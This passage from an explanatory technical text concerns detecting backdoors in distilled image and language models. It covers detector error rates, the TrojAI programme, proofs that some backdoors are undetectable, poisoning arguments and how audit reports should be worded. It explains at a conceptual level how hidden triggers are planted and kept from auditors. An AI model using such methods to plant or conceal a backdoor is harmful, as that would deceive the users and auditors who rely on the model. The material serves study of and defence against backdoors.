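If an independent second test has the same error rates and also flags the student, the odds rise by another factor of 18, to 324:99, and the probability that the student is backdoored is 77%. "Independent" means that a clean student falsely flagged by one test is no more likely to be falsely flagged by the other, and a backdoored student missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the other.

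Two tests that rest on the same assumption are not independent. For example, both might search for a small patch that sends every picture to one class. If a clean student has a natural trigger of that kind, the first test will flag it and the second probably will too. If the second test repeats 80% of the first one's false alarms and 95% of its correct detections, about 86 backdoored and 396 clean students fail both. The probability that a student failing both tests is backdoored is then 18%, hardly more than after failing one. Both tests would also miss a trigger that slightly warps the picture, so passing both is little better evidence that a student is clean than passing one.

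Lowering the false alarm rate helps more than repeating the search. If the rate is 1% instead of 5%, a model flagged once has a 48% probability of being backdoored. But by Carter and Woolson's formula, a detector has to be tested on 299 clean models without a false alarm to show that its rate is below 1%, and most of the detectors described so far were tested on far fewer.

### Where the error rates come from

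A detector's error rates are measured on models known to be clean or backdoored, and they will look too good if its developers tuned it on the same models. The TrojAI programme, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, tried to avoid this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes competitive rounds in which the organisers tested detectors on data withheld from the competing teams. The rounds covered image classifiers, text models, reinforcement-learning agents and eventually large language models, and the US standards institute NIST hosted a public leaderboard.

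Two kinds of detector emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the tester had reference models, but the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect in large ones. Trigger inversion needed much more computation and was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Methods also transferred badly between domains, so a detection rate measured on image classifiers does not show how well the same method works on text.

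The programme found that models can often develop natural triggers, which its report also calls "natural Trojans". If a detector flags a student because of a natural trigger, that is a false alarm when the tester wants to know whether somebody tampered with the student, but not when the tester wants to know whether somebody could exploit it, so the tester has to choose between these questions before counting errors.

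Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. A competition cited by Khilar partly supports this view, since gradient-based searches recovered planted triggers with a recall of about 0.16, roughly what random sentences achieved. But Khilar also reports that the method behind Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms, so Reese and colleagues' verdict seems too strong for backdoors in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response.

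Published error rates have other problems. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using three image datasets, four architectures and five attacks. They found that:

- More than 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet.
- Most tests used visible patches and altered labels. Attacks with correct labels were rare, and tests against an attacker who knew the defence were rarer still.
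- Papers seldom reported computing costs, and often said too little about what the defence does to a clean model.

Defences performed substantially worse when retested on harder datasets and stealthier attacks. The dataset is less of a concern for the white-square student, which was trained on CIFAR-10. Its labels are a bigger concern because the clean teacher agrees with them, so detection rates from ordinary altered-label attacks may not apply. Results on clean models are also missing, and without them nobody can calculate how likely a flagged model is to be backdoored.

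### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors would improve these rates, but some backdoors are provably undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train its loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing a few digits. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

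Their first result covers auditors who can only query the model. It applies to any classifier, as long as one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The attacker alters the classifier so that it changes its answer when the input contains a valid digital signature. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, so comparing them on a million pictures would reveal no difference. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature check.

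The second result covers auditors who have all the weights and the training data, but only for networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. The attacker follows the prescribed training and changes only the source of the random numbers, so that they contain a hidden pattern. An efficient auditor could train any number of reference models and still be unable to tell the backdoored network from a clean one, so having a clean teacher and a reference student doesn't help.

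For one type of network, finding the pattern would mean solving a continuous version of a problem called learning with errors. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains the ordinary version, which starts with a secret list of numbers, say (3, 5). To combine it with a random list such as (2, 4), one computes 3·2 + 5·4 = 26, takes the remainder after dividing by 17, which is 9, and adds a small error to get perhaps 10. The solver sees many such random lists and their results, and must either recover the secret or merely tell the results from random numbers. Ordinary algebra would be enough if there were no errors, but with errors and long enough lists, the problem is believed to be as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

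For the other type, the proof rests on sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint extra variation that involves only a few of many measurements. Its presumed difficulty comes from the planted clique problem. If each pair among a million people is friends with probability one half, the largest group who are all friends with each other will have fewer than 40 members. If someone secretly makes 200 people all friends with each other, that group can in principle be recognised by its size, but no efficient method is known for finding one much smaller than the square root of the population, here 1,000.

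These proofs assume that the auditor does not have the key. In the one-layer networks, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the key to the input, so anyone who obtains a triggered input and its original can subtract the original to recover the key, then use the backdoor too.

### Later results and what they cover

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse-PCA result to pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers by editing their weights. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing. The proof compares the edited model with a copy of the original with random noise added, so a user who has the original file could still see that someone had changed the weights, though not why.

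*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for a narrower class of deep networks. Honest and backdoored training produce almost the same distribution of models, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power can hardly do better than guess whether a model is backdoored. This is possible because honestly trained networks in this class contain the same weakness, and the attacker's only advantage is knowing where it is.

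That weakness lets the attacker change an input considerably while the output stays almost the same. It is therefore not the kind of backdoor defined earlier, where a small change, such as the white square, produces a chosen answer. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the backdoor in the 2022 result based on learning with errors is undetectable but gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's.

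| Result | Networks | What the attacker controls | Auditors it defeats | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | The finished model | Efficient, with queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer, random first-layer weights | The random numbers used in training | Efficient, with weights and training data | Lattice problems or planted clique are hard |
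| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | The weights | Efficient, with weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep, with a fixed random first layer that compresses the input | The random numbers for that layer | All, apart from a small error | None for hiding it; lattice problems for keeping others from using it |

### Do the assumptions still hold?

As of early December 2026, no new attack on cryptography has overturned any of these assumptions. The closest any came was in November, when Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm for some lattices with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the algorithm is far too slow to threaten current standards. The 2022 backdoor relies on unstructured lattices, for which Anthropic found no better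 attack, quantum or otherwise. CIRG regards some of Anthropic's other results as evidence for the security of unstructured lattices.

Researchers have also claimed quantum attacks on learning with errors itself. According to *Beyond LWE* (2026), Chen announced one in April 2024 and withdrew it within days because of a bug. Another researcher proposed a fix in September 2025. A draft from August 2026 claims a quantum algorithm for a related problem, but a later paper argues that the draft's approach cannot work. Even a correct quantum attack would help only an auditor with a large quantum computer.

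On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The signature backdoor needs only a secure signature scheme, so an attacker could choose one that these weaknesses don't affect.

The assumption that the planted clique problem is hard has also not been refuted. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that no efficient algorithm is known for cliques below the square-root threshold, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026) still based new encryption on the problem's difficulty.

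### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether one particular input is a trigger. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
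3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f on x* but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

The second step gives the defender a chance. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could swap the original and backdoored functions, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

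With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 minus a constant times VC·ε, and never less than one half. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the allowed functions are. It is the largest number of inputs to which they can give every possible combination of answers. For example, rules that answer 1 above some cut-off and 0 otherwise have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can answer 1 for the lower of two numbers and 0 for the higher.

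The winning strategy is a form of distillation. The defender repeatedly trains a new function on random examples of the suspect function's outputs, runs each new function on the input being tested, and takes a majority vote. If most of the new functions give a different output from the suspect function, the input is probably a trigger. Suppose ε is one in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000. The defender trains each new function on about 200,000 examples, which have at most a 20% chance of including any input whose output the attacker changed. The average prediction error is at most 0.5%, and with enough votes the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time. At a VC dimension of 100,000, the same proof doesn't guarantee that the defender does better than guessing.

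Neural networks with millions of weights are very flexible, so the guarantee covers them only when triggers are extremely rare. It also sets no limit on the defender's computing time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the functions are efficiently learnable, and they give a very fast one for small decision trees on uniformly random inputs. The defender checks whether the input ends up on an unusually deep branch, because a tree needs such a branch to change its answer for so few inputs. But if one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of moderate size.

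The white square doesn't fit the game exactly, because the attacker chooses it and patched deer are not random draws from ordinary pictures. The strategy still suggests a practical check for someone with a clean teacher, which is to run several clean reference students on each incoming picture and hold back any picture that most of them classify differently from the suspect. Ordinary disagreements would cause false alarms, and running several students takes more compute than running one.

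### Do these limits apply to a distilled student?

In every impossibility result above, the attacker sets the weights, chooses the function or controls the random numbers. Someone who can only poison the distillation data has much less control, because the student has to learn the backdoor through the developer's ordinary training. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning would be detectable, since it tends to leave statistical traces.

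Whether the limits apply therefore depends on who ran the distillation. If an outside company did, the developer can't rule out an undetectable backdoor by testing the student. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the company prove it ran the agreed training and that the developer supply or certify the random numbers. A developer who runs the distillation itself already prevents outsiders from planting a backdoor this way if it starts from random weights generated in-house, but not if it starts from a downloaded checkpoint, because the checkpoint's publisher chose those weights.

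### Whatever training can install, an auditor can learn

Poisoning may have a more basic weakness. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that it cannot give the attacker a cryptographic advantage. The argument is short:

1. A backdoor contains a rule that decides which inputs are triggers.
2. A poisoner passes this rule to the model only through labelled examples.
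3. If the trained model responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, training must have learned the rule from those examples.
4. An auditor with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

Poisoning can therefore install only rules that can be learned from examples, so an auditor can train a copy to learn them too. The copy makes the same kinds of error as the attacker's model. If a student gives the target answer for 95% of patched deer and 3% of unpatched ones, the auditor's copy should miss the trigger in about 5% of patched deer and falsely detect it in about 3% of unpatched ones.

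Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. The easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, in the style of learning with errors. Accuracy below is the average of the shares of triggers and non-triggers that each side classified correctly, so 0.5 is chance.

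| Rule, with 10,000 trigger examples | Attacker's accuracy | Auditor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret weights on all positions | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

The attacker and the auditor succeeded or failed together. The same was true of three published text attacks, one triggered by a sentence structure, one by a writing style and one by a statistical pattern of words. For the writing-style trigger, the attacker reached 0.79 and the auditor 0.80. Khilar sees the recovery of trigger words from fine-tuned weights as another instance of the argument.

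The most serious objection is that the auditor needs examples already labelled as triggers, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger has none. Kaneko states that the theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting whether one exists. In one experiment that narrows this gap, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear. The auditor got possible triggers from an existing inversion method and labelled them by observing the model's response. This worked as well as true labels for one or two strings, but needed about three times as many examples for three to eight. With ten strings, it usually did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

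The theorem also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is judged. Ma and colleagues' attack breaks this condition, because only its training pictures are altered to mislead the teacher. The theorem therefore does not cover the main case here, but that is no evidence that the white square is hard to recover. Anyone with a few deer pictures containing the square could learn to recognise it. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used such a difference between distributions to hide a trigger cryptographically.

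The argument also leaves out the harm that memorised triggers could do. With the hard rule, the models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised many triggers without learning the rule. That might be enough for an attacker who needs only one particular photograph misclassified, even though the model would fail the trigger condition and so not count as backdoored here.

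All these experiments used language models trained on labels. Nobody appears to have tested the argument on a distilled student, where a clean teacher supplies some or all of the answers.

### What an audit report may say

The wording of an audit report should match what the tests measured. The table uses the running example and some invented searches.

| Outcome | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
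| A trigger that works on new pictures | "The white square makes this student label 95% of deer as frogs. It has no such effect on the teacher or the clean reference students." | "Somebody attacked this student." |
| A flag without a working trigger | "The detector flagged the student. If 1% of such students have backdoors, the probability is about 15%." | "The student has a backdoor." |
| Nothing found | "A search for fixed patches of up to 5 by 5 pixels found none. It found all 20 that we planted in comparison students." | "The student is clean." |
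| Tests that disagree | "The patch search found nothing, but the data filter flagged 400 pictures." | "Most tests passed, so the student is safe." |

After a positive result, the tester should report the student's behaviour separately from its cause. If the trigger works on new pictures and the controls do not, the tester has observed the behaviour directly, so it hardly matters that it was unlikely beforehand. But Khaddaj and colleagues argued that a planted feature can look like a natural one, so blaming an attacker requires evidence about where the data came from. The report also shouldn't imply that this is the only trigger, or that removing it would make the student safe. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem.

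A report of a negative result should list the kinds of backdoor the search could have found. The best evidence for this comes from running the search on comparison students in which the tester has planted known backdoors of various kinds. If it finds all 20 backdoors with one kind of trigger, its true miss rate for that kind could still be as high as 14%, and it may offer no protection against other kinds. If half of all backdoors are of a type that the detector in the first example flags no more often than it flags clean students, a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.56%, not to 0.1%. The report should also identify the exact file tested, because later training or editing can add a backdoor, and say who ran the distillation and who chose the starting weights. If an outside party did either, the report should add that no test of the finished model can exclude a backdoor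 of the undetectable kind.

When tests disagree, simply counting passes and flags is misleading. If an independent test with the same error rates passes a student that the first one flagged, the probability of a backdoor falls from 15% to about 2%, still twice the starting value. If the second test can't detect the type of backdoor that the first one found, the probability stays at 15%. The report should therefore state the assumptions behind each test and which further measurement would resolve the disagreement. For example, the developer can try a candidate patch on new pictures. If a data filter has flagged 400 pictures but the student seems normal, the developer can train several new students with and without those pictures, since a single student may, by chance, not have learned the backdoor. Until the results are in, the report should list the student as "unresolved", and the developer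 can keep using the teacher.
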